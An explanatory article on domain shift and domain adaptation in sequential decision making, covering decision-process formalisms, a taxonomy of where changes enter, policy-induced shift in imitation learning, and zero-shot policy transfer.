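# Domain shift and domain adaptation in sequential decision making: few-shot adaptation and zero-shot robustness

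## Decision processes, policies and domains

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it is used on. Domain adaptation is the set of methods for handling that difference. Both terms are commonly used in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples to label new inputs. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other scanners, so software trained on the old images performs badly on the new ones.

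In sequential decision making, the system is an agent that takes a series of actions, each of which can affect what it encounters next. The agent learns in a source domain and is then used in a target domain. The classic example of a gap between the two is a robot controller that learns in simulation and then runs on real hardware. Another is a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city or at night. There are two standard responses to this gap. In zero-shot domain adaptation, the agent enters the target domain with no target data and no further training, so it has to rely on what it learned in the source domain. In few-shot domain adaptation, the agent may adjust using a small amount of target experience.

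How well few-shot adaptation or zero-shot robustness works depends on what has changed between training and deployment, but authors use "domain" to mean different things. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin et al., 2022) uses the term "domain adaptation" for problems where training and deployment share a feature space (the set of inputs the agent can receive) but differ in the distribution over it. Other definitions also include differences in the rules by which the environment responds to the agent. Distinguishing these definitions requires some formalism.

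### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$;
- an initial-state distribution $p_0(s)$;
- usually, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

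Authors differ on which components define a decision process. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, list only states, actions, transitions and rewards. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, leaves out the discount because in practice people tune it to suit the solution method. The initial-state distribution is worth keeping for domain shift, since two environments can differ only in where their runs begin.

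"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A standard MDP is also stationary, meaning its transition and reward functions do not change over time. Balloch represents a sudden change in the world with two stationary MDPs, a source and a target.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The return of a run of $H$ steps is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average:

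$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes early rewards count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). If the length of the run is fixed and known in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is the sum of the rewards.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A camera image of a door, to use Murphy's example, could come from many different places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation mechanism $P(o \mid s)$, the process that turns the state into what the agent observes. The policy then works from the observations so far, $o_{0:t}$, instead of the state. Belomestny and colleagues write the probability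 of a whole run as a product. With like factors grouped together, it reads:

$$p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \;\times\; \prod_{t=0}^{H} P(o_t \mid s_t) \;\times\; \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid o_{0:t})$$

This product doubles as a map of what can go differently in a target domain. The agent supplies only the factor $\pi$. Everything else belongs to the environment: where runs begin, how states turn into observations, and how actions lead to new states. A new camera changes the observation mechanism and leaves the dynamics alone, while a slippery floor does the opposite. (The reward function sits outside the product, because it scores a run without affecting how the run unfolds, at least so long as the policy does not take rewards as input.)

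One more quantity matters for domain shift, the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy meets each state. For runs of $H$ steps it is the average over the steps:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Runs without a fixed end need a different version of the distribution over states. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) weights step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so that early steps count for more. Belomestny and colleagues use the long-run proportions of the states, assuming that these settle. All these versions depend on both the policy and the environment, so changing either one can change the distribution.

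### Why an agent's inputs are not independent

Supervised learning normally assumes that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a classifier's average error on a large sample is a good estimate of its error on new inputs, by the law of large numbers. The assumption is often reasonable, since the label a classifier gives to one scan does not affect which scan comes next.

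An agent's actions influence which states it visits next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyze how this affects imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The recordings contain only the states the expert visits. When the learner acts, a single mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached, where it has no example to follow and is likely to go wrong again. A learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can therefore make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, on average, over $T$ steps, compared with $T\epsilon$ if its inputs were independent.

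The quadratic figure is an upper bound, but the effect is also large in concrete cases. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner receives the correct previous output as input during training but later uses its own. For an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the formula for this example gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the training error rate held at every step.

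The environment stays the same in these examples, and the learner's own policy produces the shift by leading to a different visitation distribution from the expert's. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, queries the expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. When an agent does badly in a target domain, the environment may likewise account for only part of the difference in its inputs, and the agent's own mistakes for the rest.

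### Contexts: one family, many environments

A comparison of source and target needs a way to describe several related environments at once. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supply one. A contextual MDP has a set of contexts, and each context $c$ picks out an ordinary MDP:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, P^c, r^c, p_0^c)$$

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of decision processes that share states and actions but may differ in everything else. The context stays fixed for a run and is often hidden. In the motivating example from Hallak and colleagues, the agent is a website and the context is the visitor's age, gender, location and device, which affect how the visitor behaves and may not be available to the site. The context could be included in the state, but because no transition leads from one context to another, the enlarged process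 would consist of disconnected parts. Hallak and colleagues argue that separate models are more compact.

Their definition does not let the context change what the agent observes in a given state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the context also selects the observation mechanism, and includes a probability distribution over contexts. Source and target are then two sets of contexts, which may overlap. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines a level. The agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. In the Distracting Control Suite, the context changes features such as object colours and camera angle. By contrast, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026)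 uses contextual MDPs in which only the transition dynamics vary. The framework therefore does not specify what kind of change counts as a domain shift.

Whether the agent can tell which context it is in matters a good deal. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, from context-aware policies, which also receive the context. In his toy example, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when the two differ. A policy that knows the context can be right every time, while one that sees only the state cannot tell which action is correct. Other policies fall between these extremes and infer the context from the history of a run.

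Biedenkapp also objects to treating context as static. A robot's battery charge and motor wear change during a run, partly because of what the robot does. The objection seems right for long deployments, though a fixed context is still simpler for comparing one source with one target.

The terms "contextual" and "CMDP" do not always refer to a variable that selects the version of the environment. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) uses "contextual decision processes" as a general model for agents with rich observations. The "context space" in that model is the observation space, as *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) explains. Belomestny and colleagues use CMDP to mean a constrained MDP, which puts limits on a policy's other costs or rewards.

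### Domains and tasks in supervised learning

Balloch gives the common textbook definitions of a domain and a task. A domain is an input space together with a distribution over it, $\{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$, which describes which inputs occur and how often. A task is an output space together with the probability of each output given the input, $\{\mathcal{Y}, P(Y \mid X)\}$, which describes the right answers for those inputs.

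Kouw and Loog define a domain differently, as the combination of an input space, an output space and a joint distribution $p(x, y)$. In domain adaptation, both spaces stay the same and only the distribution changes. Since $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, the change can be in the conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$, the marginal distribution $p(x)$, or both.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, carried out on its main square. People who live in the centre are over-represented, so the overall result is biased, even though the relationship between where people live and what they answer is the same in the sample as in the whole city. Weighting each answer by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the ratio of target to source probability for that kind of respondent, corrects the bias. Estimating this ratio requires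 inputs from the target but no target answers. The two populations must also overlap. If the survey rarely reached people who are common in the target population, a few respondents receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

The reverse case is concept shift, where $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose a system predicts whether flu patients will develop complications, and the clinic starts counting more conditions as complications. The same kinds of patients arrive in the same proportions, but some of their correct labels change. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this, because the inputs look the same as before, so adaptation needs labelled examples from the target domain.

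Under the textbook definitions of domain and task, concept shift is a change of task within an unchanged domain, whereas under Kouw and Loog's definition it is a change of domain. Both usages are correct, but a statement such as "domain adaptation deals only with changes in the inputs" is true only under the textbook definitions.

Balloch defines "domain" and "task" in a third way, for decision processes, because an agent samples its data through interaction and its examples are therefore not independent draws. The domain is $\{S, A, P\}$, the states, actions and transition dynamics. The task is the reward function together with the space of optimal solutions. Under this definition, a change in how the environment responds to actions is a change of domain, even if every observation looks the same.

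### A robot and two doors

A small example helps distinguish these cases. A robot faces two doors. In each trial, a sign names the left or the right door with equal probability. The named door is open and the other is locked. The robot picks a door and earns 1 if it is open and 0 if not. A run has $H$ trials.

The state in a trial is the word on the sign together with the position of the open door, and the robot observes only the sign. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the number of times the robot picks an open door. The policy "take the named door" earns $H$, while "always go left" and "toss a coin" each earn $H/2$ on average. In supervised learning terms, $X$ is the sign and $Y$ is the open door. $P(X)$ assigns probability $1/2$ to each word, and $P(Y \mid X)$ assigns probability 1 to the named door.

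Suppose the robot has learned to take the named door, and then one thing changes:

- **A.** The sign says "left" 90% of the time.
- **B.** The sign has a new colour.
- **C.** The named door is now the locked one, and the other door is open.
- **D.** A second robot sets the locks.

This is a simplified limiting case of a decision process, because the next sign is "left" or "right" with the same probabilities whichever door the robot picks. Murphy calls a problem of this form a contextual bandit, and the context here is the new sign the agent sees in each trial. In the source domain, every policy therefore has the same visitation distribution, and a wrong pick loses only one point. In a fuller version, the robot would walk through the door it picked into a corridor with its own signs, so one wrong pick could change every sign it saw afterwards.

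## What counts as a shift over a shared feature space

The narrow definition of domain adaptation that Balloch and colleagues give in NovGrid requires a shared feature space and different distributions over it. With $\mathcal{X}$ for the feature space, $S$ for source and $T$ for target:

$$\mathcal{X}_S = \mathcal{X}_T, \qquad p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$$

Both conditions are fairly clear for a classifier but ambiguous for an agent. The features could be the pixels the agent receives, the objects in the scene or the activations of its neural network. The distribution depends partly on the policy, which helps determine which states the agent visits. Two people could therefore run different policies in the same two environments and disagree about whether $p_S$ and $p_T$ differ. Holding the policy fixed resolves the ambiguity in the distribution, but the choice of features is harder to settle.

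### Three levels of sameness

In the weakest sense, two feature spaces are the same if their inputs have the same shape. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, so every colour camera with that resolution produces points in the same space. Balloch and colleagues assume that the number of actions and the size and shape of observations stay fixed in all the changes they study, although new observations may occur. A door that suddenly needs a different key also leaves the input shape unchanged, so a shared input shape does little to distinguish domain shift from other changes.

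A second sense concerns the underlying factors that produce the input. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, consider a robot arm that learns in a simulator and then works in the real world. They write that the source and target state spaces differ, because simulated and real images look so unlike each other, even though both are arrays of pixels. "Space" here seems to mean the set of images that actually occur. What the two domains share, in their account, is a set of factors $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ such as object type, colour, position and lighting. Each domain samples combinations of these factors in its own way:

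$$\hat{s}_S \sim \mathcal{G}_S(\hat{\mathcal{S}}), \qquad \hat{s}_T \sim \mathcal{G}_T(\hat{\mathcal{S}})$$

In their example, oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red rooms in the source domain, and the target domain reverses the pairing. Suppose each pairing makes up half of the cases. Then half of the objects are oranges and half of the rooms are blue in both domains, so the distribution of each factor is unchanged. The joint distribution does change, since no combination from the source occurs in the target. Weighting the source data by $p_T/p_S$, the standard correction for covariate shift, cannot help here because every combination in the target has a source probability of zero.

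The third sense concerns the learned representation. A deep reinforcement-learning agent compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and uses it to choose an action. Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for picking up oranges in the source domain will probably learn "orange in a blue room" as a single feature, since that is enough to earn the reward. That feature would not match an orange in a red room. An encoder that records object and room separately would represent both domains in the same terms, and a policy that ignored the room would work in both. DARLA trains such an encoder before the agent learns to act. In this sense, training has to produce the shared feature space, so one agent may have it and another may not, even in the same pair of environments.

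### Text agents and robots with different sensors

The difference between these levels matters most for agents that read text. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) lists chess moves, lines of a proof and words in a sentence as examples of discrete tokens that agents now predict. A single model can handle all three. If the features are tokens, chess and proof-writing share a feature space and differ in the distribution over it, so moving from one to the other counts as a domain shift, though few people would use the term that way.

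The instruction is usually part of a text agent's input. If users switch from asking for French translations to asking for German ones, $p(x)$ changes but the right output for any complete input stays the same, so what looks like a new task is formally covariate shift. The narrow definition becomes informative for text agents only when "features" means something more specific than tokens, such as topics. If a customer-service agent starts to receive more questions about deliveries and fewer about bills, the topics stay the same but their proportions change.

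The feature space can also change while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot's owner replaces its camera with a laser range finder. The input changes from an image to a list of distances, so $\mathcal{X}_S \neq \mathcal{X}_T$ and the narrow definition does not apply. The old policy cannot accept the new input, although the room, the furniture and the robot's position are unchanged. In *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) study transfer between domains whose state or action spaces differ. They observe that direct transfer is infeasible in such cases and that the agent needs a mapping from one domain to the other. They still call this "cross-domain" learning, so they do not require domains to share a feature space.

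Engineers can sometimes restore a common format. In RL-ViGen, a benchmark for visual generalisation, a controller lets a policy trained on one robot arm send commands of the same form to two other arms. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate from the published results that all seven methods tested still lost between 75% and 84% of their training return on the new arms. Despite the common format, the new arms look different and can move differently in response to the same command.

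### Five places where a change can enter

Wibowo and colleagues build a taxonomy of changes on a product much like the one for the probability of a whole run. Theirs covers a single step and includes the reward $r$. The chain rule of probability gives five factors, two of which simplify: given the state and action, the observation has no further influence on the next state or on the reward. This leaves

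$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Each factor corresponds to a component that can change. The examples below come from a grid world in which Wibowo and colleagues altered one component at a time.

| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom |
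| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The software rounds the scores from which it selects an action |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Obstacles that stood still begin to move |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | The penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1 |

The state needs its own factor only at the start of a run, because every later state is the $s'$ of the previous step. The policy factor covers both the learned policy, with parameters $\theta$, and the machinery that executes it, such as the hardware or the numerical precision. Wibowo and colleagues separate the two and count only changes to the machinery as a shift.

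They define a distributional shift as a difference between the joint distributions of two situations, with $\theta$ the same in both. A shift therefore requires a change in the mechanism that generates the data. For example, if obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent's observations keep changing without a shift, but a shift occurs if the obstacles start to move two cells per step.

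Sorting changes by component is an older idea. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) traced seven hazards for a driverless warehouse vehicle, including a new layout and an unusual starting position, to elements of the vehicle's MDP. Each hazard involved at most two elements. That MDP has no observation mechanism, so noisy sensors, which are also on the list, have to go under one of the other elements. Wibowo and colleagues, by contrast, treat observation as a separate factor.

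The factorisation also makes it possible to work out which components can move the distribution over features. Take the features to be raw observations. For a policy $\pi$ that acts on the current observation, their distribution is

$$d_\pi(o) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, p(o \mid s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the visitation distribution. The observation mechanism appears directly. Initial states, transitions and policy implementation all act through $d_\pi(s)$. Rewards have no effect unless the policy takes them as input. Four of the five components can therefore produce a shift in the narrow sense.

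A change in transition dynamics can also shift the distribution over a shared feature space. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and tries to enter the kitchen in a run of two steps. On a dry floor, it gets there by the second step with probability 0.9, so the kitchen accounts for 45% of its expected visits. On a slippery floor, the probability is 0.5 and the share is 25%. The robot sees the kitchen less often, so the distribution over features changes even though the kitchen and the camera stay the same. This change meets the narrow definition of shift, which describes an effect, but it still belongs under transitions in the taxonomy, which sorts changes by cause.

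### New proportions and a new colour

Changes A and B in the example of the robot and two doors are the simplest candidates for domain shift in the narrow sense. The robot has learned to take the door named on the sign, which is always open.

In change A, the sign reads "left" 90% of the time instead of 50%. The feature space is the same at every level, and the named door is still open, so this is covariate shift. A robot that has learned the rule properly still earns $H$, while a robot that always goes left improves from $H/2$ to $0.9H$.

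The shift matters for a robot that has learned the rule imperfectly. Suppose it obeys every sign that says "right" but only 80% of those that say "left". Its success rate is 90% in the source domain and $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 82\%$ in the target. If "right" had become the common word instead, its success rate would have risen to 98%. Someone who knew the new proportions could have predicted these figures from source data alone, since both words occur there.

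A's place in the taxonomy depends on where a run begins. If a run has $H$ trials, the first sign comes from the initial-state distribution and the rest come from the transition dynamics, so A changes both components. If the environment resets after every trial, A changes only the initial-state distribution, even though the robot's experience is the same.

In change B, the sign has a new colour. The input still has the same shape, but the robot has never received these images before. Among the underlying factors, only the colour has changed, and the word is still "left" half of the time. The robot's return depends on its learned representation. If the encoder picks out the word whatever its colour, the robot earns $H$ as before. If the encoder maps every sign in the new colour to the same latent state, the robot can no longer tell the words apart and earns about $H/2$. Unlike in A, we cannot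 tell from the source data which of these will happen, because the data contain no signs in the new colour.

It is also unclear which component B changes. Wibowo and colleagues treat any static appearance that is fixed when a run starts as part of the initial state, so they would class a repainted sign as a change to $p(s_0)$. They class lighting that changes during a run as a change to transitions, and only changes to the camera itself as changes to the observation mechanism. Others describe visual changes as changes to what the agent observes. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) creates unfamiliar inputs for visual environments by corrupting the observation, and alters physical parameters only in non-visual ones. In the two-door example, the state consists only of the word and the position of the open door, so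 B has to be a change in the observation mechanism unless the state is enlarged to include colour.

Neither convention is wrong. A repainted sign and a tinted lens could produce exactly the same pixels for a robot that looked only at the sign, so it could not tell them apart. But the choice of convention affects claims about the literature. Wibowo and colleagues sort eleven studies by component and find none that tests a change in the observation mechanism. One of the eleven changes the background colours in two visual control tasks, and they classify this as a change in the initial state. Under the other convention, that study would count as testing a change in the observation mechanism.

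There is some evidence that colour and camera changes pose different problems. Wibowo and colleagues compare RL-ViGen results on a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. The success rate of one method, PIE-G, fell from about 86% in training to 60% under the harder colour changes and 16% under the harder camera changes. Another method, SGQN, was hurt more by colour changes, falling from about 89% in training to 32% with new colours and 51% with new camera views. The training figures are estimates read off published curves. A test with new colours would have given a misleading picture of how either method copes with a moved camera.

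### The mirrored camera

Two components can change while the distribution over observations stays exactly the same. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which an agent starts on either the left or the right. At first, 70% of its runs begin on the left, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, only 30% begin on the left, and a mirrored camera shows the opposite side.

| True side | Camera shows | Probability before | Probability after |
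|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | "Right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | "Left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | "Right" | 0.3 | 0 |

The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 before and after the change. The joint distribution of states and observations has changed as much as it could, so under the taxonomy this is a shift in both the initial state and the observation mechanism. In the narrow sense, there is a domain shift if the features are the underlying states, since the share of "left" has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, but not if they are the observations, because $p_S(o) = p_T(o)$.

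Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly naming the side it is on. A policy that trusts the camera is always right before the shift and always wrong after it. In supervised learning terms, this is concept shift, so a monitor that compares the frequencies of camera images would not detect it.

Wibowo and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike a classifier, can act, and that its mirrored movements can then reveal the change. For example, the agent might step left and see the image move the wrong way.

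This case needs two changes that cancel exactly, but one change is enough if the agent starts on each side half of the time. Mirroring the camera alone then leaves the probability that it shows "left" at 0.5.

### Noise in observations and actions

Wibowo and colleagues compile results from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs different parts of the interaction between agent and environment, which show how much damage changes to different components do. The results are for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, controlled by a policy trained without noise using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The evaluation then added zero-mean random noise to either the policy's observations or its actions.

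| Noise during evaluation | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5751 | 0% |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3072 | 47% |

Wibowo and colleagues warn against concluding that the policy is much more fragile to changes in observation than to changes in dynamics, because equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong changes. Noise of 0.10 is large for a quantity that normally varies by 0.2 and negligible for one that varies by 20. A fair comparison would need a common scale, such as how far each kind of noise moves the runner from its usual path, and the table does not include one.

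The labels also depend on what $a$ denotes. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in transition dynamics because $a$ is the action before the noise is added. If $a$ were the action that reaches the joints, the same noise would be a change in policy implementation.

The benchmark also includes reward noise, which was present during training but not evaluation. Returns were 6812 with noise of 0.10 and 6351 with noise of 0.15, both higher than the baseline. Because these policies were trained differently, their returns are not comparable with the figures above and do not measure how one policy performs under a shift.

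The effect of changing a component also depends on the learning algorithm. In the grid world described above, Wibowo and colleagues made each change after 250 episodes and let the agents keep learning for another 150. An agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, succeeded in an average of 80% of the remaining episodes when obstacles began to move, and 44% when its view shifted. PPO showed the reverse pattern, with 46% for moving obstacles and 76% for the shifted view. Because the agents kept learning, these figures combine the initial drop in performance with any later recovery, but it is still hard to rank the components by difficulty without specifying the algorithm.

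### Shift caused by the policy

All the shifts so far start with a change in the environment or in the machinery that runs the policy. The distribution over features can also shift when neither changes. For example, an imitation learner's mistakes can take it away from the expert's states. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived the quadratic bound for this case.

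The square comes from a simple argument. Over $T$ steps, a learner has about $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon = 0.01$ at each step while it is on the expert's path, and errs at every step once it has left it. The probability that it is still on the path after $t$ steps is $(1-\epsilon)^t$, so its expected number of mistakes is

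$$T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\epsilon)^t$$

| Steps $T$ | If inputs stayed like the expert's ($T\epsilon$) | If the learner never recovers | Upper bound ($T^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling a short run from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes. In longer runs the growth slows because the learner cannot make more than one mistake per step.

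In many environments a learner can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself has a total cost at most $uT\epsilon$ higher than the expert's. If a car drifts slightly within its lane, the expert can correct it in a few steps and $u$ is small. If a robot falls down the stairs, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. Training on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, therefore helps most where mistakes are reversible.

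Later work brings both good and bad news, and the good news is for discrete actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result on behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions. If the learner minimises the log loss (the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded actions), the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend explicitly on the length of the run. This is because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run, so the learner is fitting entire runs and there is no separate per-step error to multiply. The older bound still holds for a given $\epsilon$, while the newer result concerns how much data the learner needs.

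The result requires the total reward of a run to stay within a fixed range, as it does when a run either succeeds or fails. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy. A robot that learns from a human may not meet this second condition, because the human has senses that the robot lacks. In that case, the two do not share a feature space.

Another condition is that the demonstrations are clean. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert that takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the learner aims to match the expert without the noise. Learning from recorded demonstrations requires a number of them that grows exponentially with the length of the run, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ for $H$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 50 steps, only about one demonstration in 194 contains no noise. If the learner can act and ask the noisy expert what to do in the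 states it reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially. Experiments with language models on modular addition and school mathematics problems agree with the theory. Learning from recorded demonstrations did about as well as interactive learning when the expert was clean, and much worse when it was noisy.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, because the learner can only approximate the expert's action rather than match it exactly, as it could a chess move. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems with different dynamics and a different expert for each. The demonstrations do not contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in.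 Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems, causing small errors to build up.

Despite this result, ordinary cloning can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) draws the same contrast between discrete and continuous actions and pursues both this remedy and action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation.

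*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains why action chunking helps. It shows that, for a certain class of smooth systems, the performance loss from an error $\epsilon$ can grow as $2^H\epsilon$ if the policy uses only the current state. With chunks of $k$ actions, the loss is at most on the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. For $H = 20$, $2^H$ is about a million, while chunks of 10 give $11^2 = 121$. But a policy that chooses a fresh action at every step, using an observation from $k$ steps ago, has the same bound. Old observations help because the agent had accumulated fewer errors when it made them, so they look more like the demonstrations. The argument requires the learner to predict the expert's actions accurately that far ahead.

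Experiments by Lazzati and colleagues partly support this. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used only the current observation succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. On a harder tool-hanging task, the figures were 28%, 75% and 52%, so delay explains only part of chunking's benefit. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to compounding errors. Human demonstrators pause, for example before pulling a drawer open, and the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

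Offline reinforcement learning has a related problem. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings of another policy and tries to do better than that policy, which means acting differently. Suppose the recorded policy chose a certain action half of the time and the learned policy chooses it 90% of the time. A run of ten such actions is then $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, times as likely under the learned policy as in the data. The agent will spend much of its time in situations that the recordings barely cover, even though the environment has not changed.

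### Whether policy-induced shift is domain shift

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift with the policy parameters held fixed, so a difference that comes only from learning does not qualify. They regard the gap between a dataset and the states a learned policy visits as a problem of data coverage. An observer cannot tell from this gap whether the environment has changed.

The shift that behaviour cloning faces at deployment arguably counts as domain shift under the narrow definition, because the training and deployment data share a feature space but have different distributions over it. Much of the imitation literature also uses the term "distribution shift". *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, describes behaviour cloning as limited by compounding error under distribution shift, and distinguishes this from its own problem, in which the dynamics may change between training and testing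 and the policy is allowed to abstain.

The wording of the definition favours the broader reading, but its context in NovGrid favours the narrower one. Balloch and colleagues present domain adaptation as one part of adaptation to novelty, and novelty as a transformation of one environment into another, so a shift without a change of environment would not fit. It is also useful in practice to separate shifts caused by the policy from shifts caused by a change of environment, because they need different remedies. More experience in the source domain can correct a shift that the policy causes there, but it may not help the agent handle a sign in a new colour.

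One can separate the effects of the policy from those of the environment by running the learned policy in both the source and target domains. Any mismatch with the training data that already appears in the source comes from the policy, and the difference between the two runs comes from the change of environment. It seems best to reserve "domain shift" for that difference.

Even then, the two effects interact. The table includes a learner that never recovers from a mistake. If a new domain raises its error rate on the expert's path from 1% to 2%, its expected number of mistakes over 50 steps rises from 10.9 to 18.8. The increase would be only 0.5 if its inputs stayed like the expert's. The change of environment causes the whole increase, but most of the extra mistakes happen because the learner leaves the expert's path sooner.

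## Zero-shot domain adaptation: a fixed policy for unseen domains

Designers of a zero-shot policy have to prepare it for changes they have not seen, so they must make assumptions about those changes. They might assume that certain features of the input will keep their meaning, or that the target will resemble something in a broad training set. They might also list the environments the agent could face and prepare the policy for the worst of them.

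### What the agent may know and how far it must generalise

Kirk and colleagues define the problem precisely under the name zero-shot policy transfer. In a contextual MDP, the designer chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps, and the aim is a policy with the highest average return in the test contexts:

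$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[J(\pi, c)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi, c)$ is the value of the policy in context $c$. In Procgen, the agent gets 25 million steps on its training levels.

During training, the agent may see the context, such as a simulator's lighting setting, and the learning algorithm may choose which training contexts to use. The agent gets no data from the test environments in advance and cannot carry anything over from one test run to the next, though a policy with memory may still adjust within a run. Kirk and colleagues say these rules exclude domain adaptation, because they use that term for methods that use target data, but Higgins and colleagues use it for agents that never train in the target domain.

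There are practical reasons to accept such strict rules. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms need too much data, or make too many dangerous mistakes, to learn in the real world. A fixed policy also needs only one safety audit, while a policy that keeps learning may need a new one after every update. Even an agent that will keep learning has to behave acceptably when it is first deployed.

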